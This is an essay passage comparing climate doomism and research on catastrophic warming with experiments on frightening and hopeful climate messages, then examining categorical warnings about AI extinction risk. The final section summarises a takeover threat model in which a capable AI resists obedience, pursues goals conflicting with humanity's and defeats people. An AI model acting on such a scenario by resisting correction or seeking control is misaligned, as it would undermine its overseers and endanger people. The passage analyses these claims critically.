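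Few climate scientists expect human extinction, so the responses to Gates's memo were mostly about priorities. Mann said that Gates had it backwards because nothing threatened developing countries more than the climate crisis. Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist at Princeton, saw a false choice between cutting emissions and helping the poor, and predicted that opponents of climate policy would misuse the memo. Within days, Trump claimed it as a victory over the climate change "hoax". Opponents exploited this reassuring message, and later the retirement of a frightening scenario, so the risk that someone will exploit a statement is a poor guide to whether it should be made.

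### The case for studying the worst

The most substantial answer to the critics of doom came from scientists who thought their colleagues were neglecting the real danger. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues called for systematic research into whether climate change could cause worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction. Their co-authors included Rockström, Schellnhuber and Steffen, who had all made remarks that defenders of Hallam or Bendell could cite.

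The critics start from the distribution of possible outcomes. The best estimate of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2 in the air, is 3°C, but Kemp and colleagues cite an 18% probability that it exceeds 4.5°C. Damage probably rises faster than temperature, so the unlikely hot outcomes could account for much of the total risk. Planners therefore have reason to consider them, just as householders have reason to insure against a fire that probably won't happen.

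Their argument extends beyond rising temperature. Climate change could set off wars or help diseases spread. It could strain food, water and finance at the same time, so that several systems fail together, and leave societies too weak to recover from another disaster. They define a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population, and a "decimation" as the loss of a tenth, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. The actuaries' table that Hallam later misread uses the same two labels for the same percentages.

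Kemp and colleagues say that research neglects such outcomes. Word counts of IPCC reports show that warming of 3°C or more gets less attention than its likelihood justifies, and that attention has moved towards 2°C and below. They blame the Paris targets, the difficulty of the research and a scientific culture that tends to "err on the side of least drama". The phrase comes from a 2013 paper by Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, who found that scientists had tended to underpredict some important aspects of climate change. They suggested that the values of restraint and scepticism make researchers more afraid of raising a false alarm than of failing to raise a justified one.

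This bias doesn't affect every prediction. In 2017 Mann cited one of his own studies, which found that climate models had slightly overpredicted warming in the first decade of this century. The long use of RCP8.5 as the "business as usual" scenario also erred on the side of more drama.

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that researchers should study catastrophe but denied that they were neglecting it. The high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 and its successor made up roughly half of all scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on impacts. Kemp and colleagues had themselves used SSP3-7.0, a scenario that Burgess and colleagues considered implausible, to estimate that two billion people could live in extreme heat by about 2070, against 30 million today. The new scenario set supports that judgment, since its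 highest pathway has lower emissions and less warming by 2100 than SSP3-7.0.

*Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), by Kemp and colleagues, answered that a count of high-emissions scenarios does not measure research into catastrophe. A study can use RCP8.5 to project crop yields without examining what happens when several harvests fail and governments close their borders. Kemp and colleagues are right about this. Both sides could cite a count of IPCC text because the literature contained plenty about extreme emissions and very little about social breakdown.

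Their attempt to quantify the danger is less convincing. They list five places where things could go wrong: emissions, the Earth's response, impacts, the fragility of societies and how people react. If each independently has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance that all five do is 0.99⁵, or about 95%, which leaves a 5% chance of disaster. The arithmetic is correct, but the 99% is only an illustration, and using 99.9% instead would cut the chance of disaster to 0.5%. The five also aren't really separate routes to disaster, because high emissions kill people only through impacts on societies, so multiplying their probabilities this way has little meaning.

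The two sides also disagreed about the effects of talking about catastrophe. Burgess and colleagues warned that fear of it can justify terrible policies, citing the overpopulation scares of the 1960s and 1970s, which contributed to forced sterilisation and China's one-child policy. They also suggested that catastrophism may be harming young people's mental health, and cited a survey in which 45% said that thoughts about climate change affected their daily lives. That survey can't distinguish distress about exaggerated claims from distress about accurate ones. Kemp and colleagues replied that knowledge of the worst case can mobilise people. Their example was research on nuclear winter in the 1980s, which they said had strengthened the movement for disarmament, but a single historical example is also weak evidence.

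According to Fortune (2022), the *Climate Endgame* team had acknowledged that fearful messages could encourage doomism and recommended using messengers the public trusts. In *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022) agreed that the research was needed but still feared that it would portray climate change as unsolvable and might even trigger inaction.

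Bendell's supporters and other critics suspect that attacks on doomism are meant to suppress despair, and that the charges of error are a pretext. They have some evidence. Bhowmik and colleagues accepted a research agenda but worried about its mood, and Mann and Hotez applied the doomist label to Hansen for a forecast that was right about 1.5°C. But the suspicion is unfair to Gavin Schmidt and the reviewers of Wallace-Wells, who identified specific errors that would have been errors whatever the article's tone. McIntosh, who sides with the critics of doomism, concedes that alarmists may turn out to be right, though "by the wrong process". A friend of his defended Bendell by arguing that people may have to break down before they can break through to a new way of living. This argument and Mann's fear of paralysis both rest on predictions about how people respond to frightening messages, which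 climate science cannot settle.

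## What experiments and surveys found about frightening climate messages

Mann predicts that frightening people about the climate will make them give up, while many campaigners expect fear to make them act. Psychologists have tested both predictions by showing different messages to randomly assigned groups and comparing what people then believe, support or do. The effects are mostly small and depend on what the researchers measured. For example, the same message can make people more willing to post about climate change without increasing their support for a carbon tax.

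Many researchers report an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. At d = 0.3, the average person who saw the message scores higher than about 62% of those who did not. At d = 0.08 the figure is 53%, and with no effect it would be 50%.

### The experiments behind the backfire claim

The idea that dire warnings backfire owes much to two small experiments that Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer of the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2011. They suspected that such warnings threaten people's belief that the world is safe, stable and fair, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. Someone who holds that belief strongly may find it easier to doubt the warning than to give up the belief.

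Researchers first measured 97 Berkeley undergraduates' belief in a just world by asking how far they agreed with statements such as "people get what they deserve". The students then read an article on global warming that began with facts from the IPCC. Half read a version that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and half read one that ended with possible solutions, such as new technology to cut emissions. Students who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical about global warming, especially if they believed strongly in a just world. Strong believers who read about solutions became less sceptical.

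The second experiment had 45 volunteers, recruited through the classified-advertising site Craigslist. Half of them unscrambled sentences about justice prevailing, a task meant to strengthen their belief in a just world. All of them then watched a video that showed children in danger from global warming. Afterwards, the half who had unscrambled those sentences were more sceptical and less willing to reduce their carbon footprint. Because everyone watched the same frightening video, the experiment tested the effect of the sentences rather than the effect of the video.

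Both samples were far too small to reliably detect effects of the size that later studies found. As a rule of thumb, researchers need about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. Feinberg and Willer could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.6 or more with about 48 students per group, and about 0.85 or more with 22 volunteers per group. To detect an effect of 0.08, they would have needed 2,500 people in each group.

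Both men later accepted this criticism. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) called the original studies underpowered and proposed replications with 6,860 participants, compared with 142 in 2011. They also described the two articles more precisely, as "dire and solvable" and "dire and unsolvable". All the students had therefore read bad news, and the difference between the groups was whether a solution followed. Even if the finding is right, it only supports adding solutions to frightening messages, and the 2011 samples are too small to establish it.

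Sceptics may also be easier to reach than climate advocates think. In a preregistered American experiment, sceptics read real news articles about climate change. Advocates had predicted that the articles would not change sceptics' views, and sceptics had predicted that the articles would harden their scepticism. Instead, reading them made sceptics significantly more concerned, though the effects on their support for policies and willingness to change their behaviour were mixed. The result is evidence against a general backfire effect, but the experiment did not test the most extreme messages, such as prophecies of doom.

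Other findings about emotional climate messages have failed to replicate. *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, covers a 2018 study of fear and humour in climate messages. Skurka and colleagues repeated the study in 2021 with the same materials, measures and design and could not reproduce the main effects.

### The threat-and-efficacy model

Most research on frightening messages comes from public health, where the usual theory is Kim Witte's extended parallel process model. *Assessment of Local Public Health Workers' Willingness to Respond to Pandemic Influenza* describes the model as two judgements made in order. People first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them, and they ignore the message if the threat seems trivial or remote. *Efficacy and Threat Language in PFAS Messaging* gives the example of someone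 who knows that PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals, can damage health but assumes the local water supply is clean.

People who do feel threatened then consider whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). If they believe both, they act to reduce the danger. Otherwise, they try to reduce their fear by denying the threat or not thinking about it.

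The model fits both sides of the climate dispute. Mann's despairing reader and a new recruit to Extinction Rebellion both feel a severe threat, but the reader sees no response that would work, while the recruit thinks mass protest might force governments to act. If the model is right, "twelve years to halve emissions" should affect people very differently from "too late to stop collapse", even if the two warnings are equally frightening.

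Research across all topics supports fear appeals more than their critics would expect. Tannenbaum, Wilson, Albarracín and colleagues (2015) combined 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people, and found an average effect of d = 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. They identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, though the appeals were more effective when they included statements about efficacy. Fear appeals also worked better for one-time actions, such as a screening test, than for actions people must repeat.

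A later meta-analysis, covering 19,736 people, separated the two kinds of efficacy. Fear appeals influenced behaviour more when they explained that the recommended response worked, but telling people they could carry it out made no difference. The evidence therefore clearly supports only half of the model's second step. A frightening message is probably less effective without a solution, which is a milder conclusion than the model's prediction of denial.

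Climate change is a harder case than smoking or vaccination, because nobody can stop global warming by changing their own habits. Whether a response works depends on what governments and millions of other people do. *The Influence of Climate Change Efficacy Messages and Efficacy Beliefs on Intended Political Participation* therefore distinguishes people's confidence that they can take part in politics from their confidence that the political system will respond, and treats whether the response would work as a third question. A campaigner might persuade someone on one of these points but not the others.

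Direct tests of the model on climate messages have been disappointing. *Climate Catastrophe*, a thesis from Victoria University of Wellington, tested four versions of a message, with high or low fear and with or without advice on effective action. The author expected that, when combined with advice, milder fear would work best for household measures such as saving energy, and stronger fear for protest. Overall, the strong and mild versions did not differ in their effect on people's intentions to take either kind of action.

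*The effects of fear appeals on reactance in climate change communication* (2024) reports an online experiment on whether frightening messages provoke reactance, the resistance people feel when somebody seems to be limiting their freedom. The more threatening version increased fear. Asking individuals to change produced more reactance than asking for a change in policy, and the level of threat did not significantly alter that difference. This suggests that some of the hostility people attribute to alarming messages is hostility to being told how to live. Extinction Rebellion addressed its demands to the government, so its tone may not have been what put people off, though this evidence does not cover its roadblocks.

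### Sharing, policy support and effort

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment in this field, which ran in 63 countries between July 2022 and July 2023. Each of the 59,440 participants received one of eleven psychological interventions or, as a control, read a passage from a literary text. One intervention was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, meant to provoke negative emotions. All participants then answered questions about their belief in climate change, their support for nine policies such as higher carbon taxes, and their willingness to share a fact about diet and emissions on social media.

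Finally, participants could do up to eight pages of a dull task, picking out certain numbers from a list. For each completed page, the researchers paid for a tree to be planted. This was the only outcome that required real effort.

| Outcome | Effect of the doom message | Best intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | No clear effect on average | Making climate change feel closer, +2.3% |
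| Support for climate policy | No clear effect on average; lower among people with low to moderate belief | Writing a letter to a future generation, +2.6% |
| Willingness to share information | +12.1% | The doom message |
| Tree-planting task | Fewer pages than the control group | None did better than the control |

The doom message increased online sharing more than anything else tested, even among people who doubted climate change. But it did not change average support for climate policy, and it reduced support among people who started below about 65 on a 100-point scale of belief in climate change. A campaign would most need to win over these people, though they were a minority of the sample, in which average belief was almost 86.

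The tree-planting result is the strongest experimental support for Mann's claim. In a commentary published by Resilience, some of the researchers called doom and gloom "the absolute worst for motivating action" and said critics were right to worry about demoralising the public.

Vlasceanu and colleagues are more cautious. The interventions that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest, and people have limited time for an online survey. When the researchers adjusted for the time each intervention took, some of the negative effects remained, while five other interventions, not including the doom message, now increased tree planting. Writing a letter to a future generation, the best intervention for policy support, had also reduced tree planting, and it is hard to call that letter demoralising. The researchers mention learned helplessness, a sense that individual effort is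 futile, as only one of several possible explanations. Skipping some pages of a number-spotting task at the end of a questionnaire is also very different from leaving a political movement.

In a linked study, the researchers asked academics and members of the public to predict the results among American participants. The academics predicted effects on belief and policy support better than the public did. For tree planting, neither group beat simple rules such as assuming that no intervention would have any effect. Skea and Mann were both confident about how frightening messages affect people's willingness to act, which behavioural scientists who study the subject could not predict.

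### Hopeful, pessimistic and fatalistic endings

Three American experiments tested how much the ending of a climate message matters. In the first, 200 people read a text with an optimistic or a pessimistic ending. In the second, 449 people watched a video in which only the last six seconds differed, then read the matching text. The pessimistic ending still acknowledged that people could turn things around. On a scale from 0 to 7, people in the first experiment rated the risk from global warming at 5.66 on average after the pessimistic ending and 5.20 after the optimistic one. In the second, the averages were 5.56 and 5.17. Both effect sizes were slightly under d = 0.25, although the first difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

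The third experiment, with 1,115 people from a nationally representative panel, directly tested a doomist message by adding a fatalistic ending in which it was already too late. Participants' agreement that "my actions have an influence on climate change" did not differ between the optimistic, pessimistic and fatalistic versions. The pessimistic and fatalistic endings produced stronger emotions than the optimistic one.

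The researchers argued that pessimism increases people's sense of influence by arousing emotion, because participants who felt stronger emotions also tended to believe that their actions mattered. But people who already care about the climate would probably both feel more strongly and believe this. The groups did not differ overall, so the experiment gives little reason to think that pessimism empowers people, and it does not support the fear that it paralyzes them either. Participants rated the fatalistic ending as only slightly more negative than the pessimistic one, so a blunter version might have had more effect. The researchers also did not measure whether participants went on to do anything.

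Messages designed to raise hope also have weak effects. *Hopium or empowering hope?* (2023), a meta-analysis of 46 studies, found that they increased engagement with climate change by only d = 0.08 on average. Telling people that society can solve the problem had an effect of 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. More in-depth interventions had a larger effect, 0.49, but that figure comes from only two studies.

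Surveys in the same meta-analysis found that the link between hope and engagement depended on what people were hopeful about, so a general argument about hope and despair is unhelpful. People who felt hopeful about taking action themselves were more engaged (a correlation of 0.40), while those whose hope rested on climate change not being a problem were less engaged (−0.40). Hope about climate change in general had a correlation of only 0.13. A campaigner who replaces a frightening message with a soothing one may therefore encourage the kind of hope associated with less engagement.

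There is less evidence about people who already believe that disaster is coming. In *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, researchers at the University of British Columbia describe a measure of end-of-world beliefs that separates how soon people expect the end from whether they think humans are causing it. In the United States, these beliefs were strongly linked to how people respond to climate change, pandemics, nuclear conflict and new technologies. Expecting the end does not by itself make a person oppose climate policy. One of the researchers pointed out that someone who thinks humans are bringing on the apocalypse through climate change will react to environmental policy very differently from someone who expects it by divine prophecy.

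In another survey, 1,580 Americans answered questions based on twelve common arguments for delaying climate action, of the kind Lamb classified. Most of the arguments were widely believed, but some correlated more strongly with policy preferences than others. These correlations are hard to interpret, because someone who dislikes carbon taxes for other reasons has a motive to say it is too late for them to help.

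### Deadlines and certainty

In 2021 researchers tested the twelve-year climate deadline on more than 1,000 members of an online panel. According to the University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action*, the deadline made people see climate change as a greater threat and increased support for making it a government priority. This result supports using the slogan, which critics had expected to cause hopelessness and disengagement. Asayama and colleagues had feared what climate deadlines would do to the public, but they had no data.

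Agreeing that governments should prioritize climate change is easier than accepting a particular policy with costs. In the experiments in *Emphasizing urgency of climate change is insufficient to increase policy support* (2021), which involved 9,911 eligible voters in Germany and the United States, stressing the urgency of the problem was not enough to win support for bold policies. Adrian Rinscheid, one of the researchers, told Scimex in *The urgency of the climate crisis is not convincing us to make sacrifices for the planet* that they had thought politicians might be able to win support this way.

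Researchers at King's College London found that people feel more urgency when told how much time is left than when given a calendar year. That may help explain why "twelve years left" spread so much further than "45% by 2030", although both refer to the same year. The German and American experiments suggest that this extra urgency would not be enough to win support for policies.

Campaigners' own tests sometimes show larger effects. In Climate Advocacy Lab's *Later Is Too Late*, people in 23 countries read one of several arguments for climate action or none. An argument about protecting future generations raised strong support for government action by 11 percentage points, and one about making polluters accountable raised it by 7.

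The campaigners' 11-point effect could be about the same size as the 2.6% effect that Vlasceanu and colleagues found for writing a letter to a future generation. The campaigners counted people who gave the top answer on a five-point scale, while Vlasceanu and colleagues averaged scores from 0 to 100. If 11% of people move up one step, from 4 to 5, and each step is worth 25 points out of 100, the average rises by 0.11 × 25 = 2.75 points.

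Researchers have also examined whether people take an outcome more seriously when it is stated as certain, as in a categorical warning. A 2015 study by Ballard and Lewandowsky suggested that they do. It compared describing a climate outcome as certain to happen at an uncertain time with describing an uncertain outcome at a fixed date. FORRT's *When, not if* lists a 2019 paper with two attempts to replicate this, and neither found any difference between the formats.

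An experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries compared two messages about scientific agreement. The first said that scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. It improved people's knowledge of that consensus (d = 0.47) and slightly increased their belief in climate change (0.06 to 0.10), but did not directly increase support for public action. The second added that scientists also agree that climate change is a crisis, which brought no further benefit. The experiment tested moderate wording, so it does not rule out that a more extreme warning, such as "billions will die", would have an effect. Still, there is little experimental evidence that campaigners gain anything by sounding more certain than is accurate.

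### The American megastudies of 2026

*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the ten most-cited climate messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. A megastudy tests many messages at once on the same kind of sample, so researchers can compare them directly. The journal accepted the study's design before the results were known, so it could not reject the paper for finding little. Six messages improved several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes.

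They also found that persuasiveness varied little between supporters of different parties, although many theories of climate communication assume that a message that persuades one side will have no effect on the other or alienate it. The matter isn't settled, because the 63-country study found that its doom message lowered policy support among people with weaker belief in climate change. Still, party loyalty alone seems a poor predictor of who will reject a message.

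The other large American study was about activism, which is closer to what Extinction Rebellion wanted from people. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 interventions on 31,324 people. The most consistently effective one described successful campaigns, such as the youth-led Sunrise Movement's work for climate legislation, and told people that taking part would make them happier. It increased public advocacy, such as signing up for a newsletter or promising to attend a march, by 10 percentage points (d = 0.30) and political advocacy by 6 points (d = 0.16). Follow-up analyses suggested it worked mainly by strengthening people's belief that collective action succeeds.

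Another intervention came close to the kind of message prescribed in the threat-and-efficacy model. It combined warnings about rising seas, stronger hurricanes and damage to food supplies with a statement that the most vulnerable people would suffer most although they had contributed least to climate change, followed by possible solutions. It did not rank first for increasing public, political or financial advocacy, or for changing lifestyles.

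Bad news could still help, however. The most effective intervention for lifestyle changes raised commitments to eat less beef or fly less by 6 points. It corrected people's beliefs about what climate change costs households and asked them to write about the disruption they would feel most in their own lives and what they might do about it. Its message was about energy bills and food prices, which readers can check.

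Goldwert and colleagues measured two real actions as well as promises. In the control group, 41% of people wrote a letter to their political representative, which the researchers delivered. The intervention that increased letter writing the most presented protecting the environment as patriotic. It multiplied the odds of writing by 1.27, which corresponds to about 47% of people. An appeal to keep America's natural heritage pure increased donations the most (d = 0.18). Voelkel and colleagues had found no effect on donations from any message, perhaps because they used short texts, while many of the interventions tested by Goldwert and colleagues asked participants to write something.

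The message about collective action described a campaign that won something, which gives readers a group to join and a reason to think that joining works. This may explain why it succeeded when, in the hope meta-analysis, telling people that society can solve climate change did almost nothing. Readers can agree that society can solve the problem and still leave it to others.

### Climate anxiety among young people

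Critics of doomism also worry about the distress that frightening messages cause, apart from any effect on people's politics. In the survey that Burgess and colleagues cited, published in 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues questioned 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, including Britain, India, Nigeria and the United States. Of these, 45% said that climate change affected their daily lives, 59% were very or extremely worried about it, and more than half agreed that "humanity is doomed".

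These answers show that fear and fatalism are common among young people, but not that campaigners caused these feelings. The survey questioned each person only once, did not randomly assign anyone to see or avoid alarming messages, and did not measure how many such messages each person had already seen. Hickman and colleagues also found that distress was correlated with a belief that governments were failing to respond. Government inaction could therefore be a cause of distress, but a correlation can't establish that either.

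The survey also cannot show that frightened young people give up. Other surveys have repeatedly found that people more distressed about climate change are more active in campaigns against it. Distress may lead to activism, activists may come across more distressing material, or both may come from caring about the subject. In one small online experiment with 379 participants, fear-based climate messages increased both eco-anxiety and environmentally friendly behaviour, which fits the first explanation. But a message that makes someone more active can still harm their mental health.

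### What a single message cannot show

Nearly all these experiments measured what people said or did within minutes of seeing one message. Of the 24 experiments in *Hopium or empowering hope?*, 21 measured engagement immediately and only three followed up with participants later. Most outcomes were opinions or intentions. Goldwert and colleagues found that 65% of their control group, who had seen no message, said they would commit to attending a climate march, which is far more than the share of people who actually attend one.

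People in the control groups had also lived through years of climate coverage, so the experiments estimate the effect of one more warning on people who have already heard many. They cannot show how those people would think if the movement had used different language since 2018. Frightening messages may lose their effect through repetition, slowly wear people down, or keep the subject in the news. A single session also could not detect a loss of trust when a deadline passes, which is a question for research on false alarms.

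Averages can also hide effects on the few people who matter most to a protest movement. Suppose a warning persuades one person in a thousand to risk arrest and leaves everyone else unmoved. Researchers running an experiment with 1,000 people per group would expect one extra recruit and report no effect. In a country of 60 million, the same message would produce 60,000 activists, forty times the crowd at Extinction Rebellion's first demonstration. Likewise, if a message made one in ten committed organisers despair and leave the movement, the effect would hardly show in a sample of the general public. Only one of the 46 studies in the hope meta-analysis focused on climate activists, the group whose despair worries Mann most.

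## Categorical warnings about AI: a book title, a resignation and a dated scenario

Three recent warnings about AI reached people far outside the field: a scenario with a year in its name, a book whose title states its thesis, and a resignation that an Anthropic employee announced on social media. The people who issued them disagree about how likely disaster is, although headlines and placards can make their views sound alike. These warnings weren't based on a report comparable to the IPCC's SR15, so the best way to check each short version is to compare it with what the same people say at greater length.

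### What the book claims

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) write that everyone on Earth will die if somebody builds an artificial superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and something like "the present understanding of AI". The title omits these two conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares add that they are not exaggerating for effect. They consider death the default outcome but call the situation "not hopeless", because nobody has built a superintelligence yet and people can still prevent it.

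*The title is reasonable*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that defends the book, explains that because of the two conditions, the claim does not contradict people who expect researchers to understand AI far better before superintelligence arrives, or who expect a new and more predictable way of building AI. The claim also has no date, though Yudkowsky and Soares guess at one elsewhere. BroBible's *Scientists Warn 'Everyone, Everywhere' Will Die Once Artificial Superintelligence Is Developed* quotes them as saying that superintelligence could come in two to five years and that they would be surprised if it took more than twenty.

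Yudkowsky and Soares start their argument with how companies make AI. Engineers grow a modern system through training rather than writing it line by line, and they cannot say with much confidence how capable the next one will be or how it will behave in unusual situations. An AI that can do months of open-ended research has to notice new problems and set itself new goals. It would do better at those goals if it did not have to obey anyone, so keeping it obedient gets harder as it becomes more capable. They conclude that a sufficiently capable AI will have aims that conflict with ours and will easily win the conflict. It would then use up the Earth's resources for its own ends, and people would die as a result.

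They usually give several reasons for a step in their argument, so a reader who rejects one still has to answer the rest. For example, they respond to the hope that an AI might keep people as pets by saying that people keep dogs and not wolves, and they ask the reader to imagine human beings transformed in a similar way.

### How certain Yudkowsky and Soares are

In the book's online FAQ, quoted in *The title is reasonable*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the title is not meant to express "complete certitude". They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend, but nobody would blame the person who shouted for leaving that out. In the same answer, they write that superintelligent AI would be "overwhelmingly more likely" to kill everyone than to let people live.

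The title therefore replaces a very high probability with certainty, which is a much smaller change than the one from the IPCC's "likely" to "will". The poison analogy is a good defence of the wording, but as a defence of the confidence behind it, it has the same weakness as Roger Hallam's comparison of himself to a doctor with a cancer patient. People know that poison kills because it has killed before, but nobody has yet encountered a superintelligence, so the confidence has to come from argument.

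Some of the confidence comes from the failure of MIRI's workshops on how to build an AI that would let people correct its mistakes. The mathematicians who attended, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, did not come up with a really good idea. *The title is reasonable* treats this failure as a main source of the confidence and calls its omission from the book unfortunate. The failure is evidence that the problem is hard but weak evidence that nobody will solve it in time, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that the world has put far less effort into it than into string theory.

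Many people who share their worry are less certain. The essay's author thinks the title is "probably true", but is less confident than Yudkowsky and Soares and would welcome someone publicly arguing that "everyone probably dies but it's hard to know". The book's web page includes an endorsement from Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. He says he is sceptical that AI is heading towards human extinction, but wants people to consider the book's proposals.

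In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, put the chance that a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its makers did not intend, would kill all humans at less than 50%. An AI that cared about people even slightly might keep them alive, because doing so would slow its industrial expansion only a little. *The title is reasonable* answers that an AI planning to settle the universe would lose many galaxies' worth of resources from any delay. Both sides accept that people would have lost control, but they disagree about how much an AI would give up for a weak preference, which nobody can measure because no such AI exists.

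Another objection concerns the word "It" in the book's title, which assumes a threshold at which an AI is capable enough to defeat humanity. Some researchers reject that assumption. They think people can keep making a takeover harder while getting useful work out of AIs that are strong but not overwhelming. Treating a gradual scale as a threshold was also one of the changes that turned SR15 into a slogan, but anyone could check the report and see that it described no cliff at 1.5°C. The two sides disagree about whether AI has a cliff, so the book's threshold cannot count as a distortion of an agreed finding.

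*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a blogger who had called the book overconfident, offers a subtler defence by separating claims about AI from claims about confidence. It says the book argues that everyone will die, not that readers should be more than 90% sure of it. The distinction is logically sound but does not help readers much. People who hear a flat statement that something will happen are likely to assume that the speaker is very confident, and in this case that assumption would be correct.

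The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) also criticized the book's overconfidence, but warned against dismissing the book for it, because a person can be overconfident and inconsistent "and still be right". This is correct and applies to all the cases here. Showing that a speaker is too sure lowers the probability of their prediction from near 100%, but it might still be very high.

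### The case for saying it bluntly

Soares defends blunt language on practical grounds. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he urges people to say what they believe about the danger, "loudly and often", even if they work in policy. He argues that listeners pick up on social cues, so they treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful when the speaker seems ashamed of it. They are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker presents it as an obvious and serious threat.

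The climate experiments do not test this directly, because they varied the text of messages and not the manner of the person delivering them. In those experiments, making a message sound more certain had little benefit. But Soares advises people to be open about whatever they believe, and someone who thinks the risk is 10% can follow that advice by saying so without embarrassment. The advice supports the title only because he and Yudkowsky really are nearly certain.

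Their sincerity is one of the few points that the essay in their defence presents as certain. It cites their years of consistent writing in response to people who accuse them of exaggerating. Under the definition of alarmism used for the climate cases, however, the test is whether the evidence supports a danger that large and that certain, regardless of sincerity. People who know the arguments well are divided on this.

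Others have shortened the claim further. BroBible's headline is that everyone will die "once" somebody develops superintelligence, which drops the conditions about present techniques and understanding and also turns "if" into "when", though the article quotes the full sentence. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, gives the claim in full and includes the statement that the situation is not hopeless. Yudkowsky and Soares have little ground to object to the missing conditions, since their own title leaves them out too. The loss of "if" matters more, because without it the warning no longer implies that people have a choice.

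### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the main early stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and they were racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quotes his statement that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade".

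The sentence uses "could" and reports what other people believe. Coxon was more categorical about what AI would be able to do, predicting that there will "soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, 2026). His main complaint was about the AI companies' conduct. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), he said that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. In the same account, he said that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

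Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" His own estimate was ">10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making it reliably do what people want) and was "not clearly on track to" have one.

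Hubinger was endorsing Coxon's statement, but their time limits differ. Coxon's "end of the decade" was about four years away, and Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. If the risk were spread evenly, a 10% chance over ten years would be about 4% over the first four. Hubinger gave no such breakdown and may well think the danger is concentrated in a few years. His figure is also a minimum, so his actual estimate could be 11% or 60%. As Stanciuc noted, it is a personal estimate. Hubinger gave no calculation for it, and nobody can check it the way Myles Allen's readers could check the date for 1.5°C.

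Two employees also do not establish what "the people building AI" think. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, mentions that Samuel Marks, who works on oversight at Anthropic, also backed Coxon. With Marks, three people with relevant knowledge have spoken up, which deserves some weight but does not measure opinion in the industry.

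### How others repeated Coxon and Hubinger

Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views by the time he spoke to Axios the following day. Given an audience that large, most news organisations kept his meaning surprisingly well. Huamani (2026), for the Associated Press, wrote of AI's "potential to elude human control". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns*, put Coxon's phrase about gambling in Fortune's headline, and a gamble may turn out well. The Mediaite headline that Hopkins cites says that AI "may" kill us all. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) had the dramatic headline "Crunch Time for Humanity", but the article says that AI could become extremely dangerous if developers fail to solve basic safety problems.

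There were smaller distortions elsewhere. Stanciuc's otherwise careful article reported Hubinger as saying that Anthropic "is not on a path to finding" a plan. Hubinger had written "not clearly on track", which leaves open the possibility that it is. Hopkins described Hubinger as Coxon's "safety chief" and "boss", although Coxon worked on a different team. This made Hubinger's agreement sound more like an official admission than it was. Neither Hopkins nor Coxon is a doomist. Hopkins wrote that the danger was worse than nuclear war but "considerably" easier to solve, because a few American companies that share a labour pool could agree to slow down. He reported that Coxon was also optimistic about coordination.

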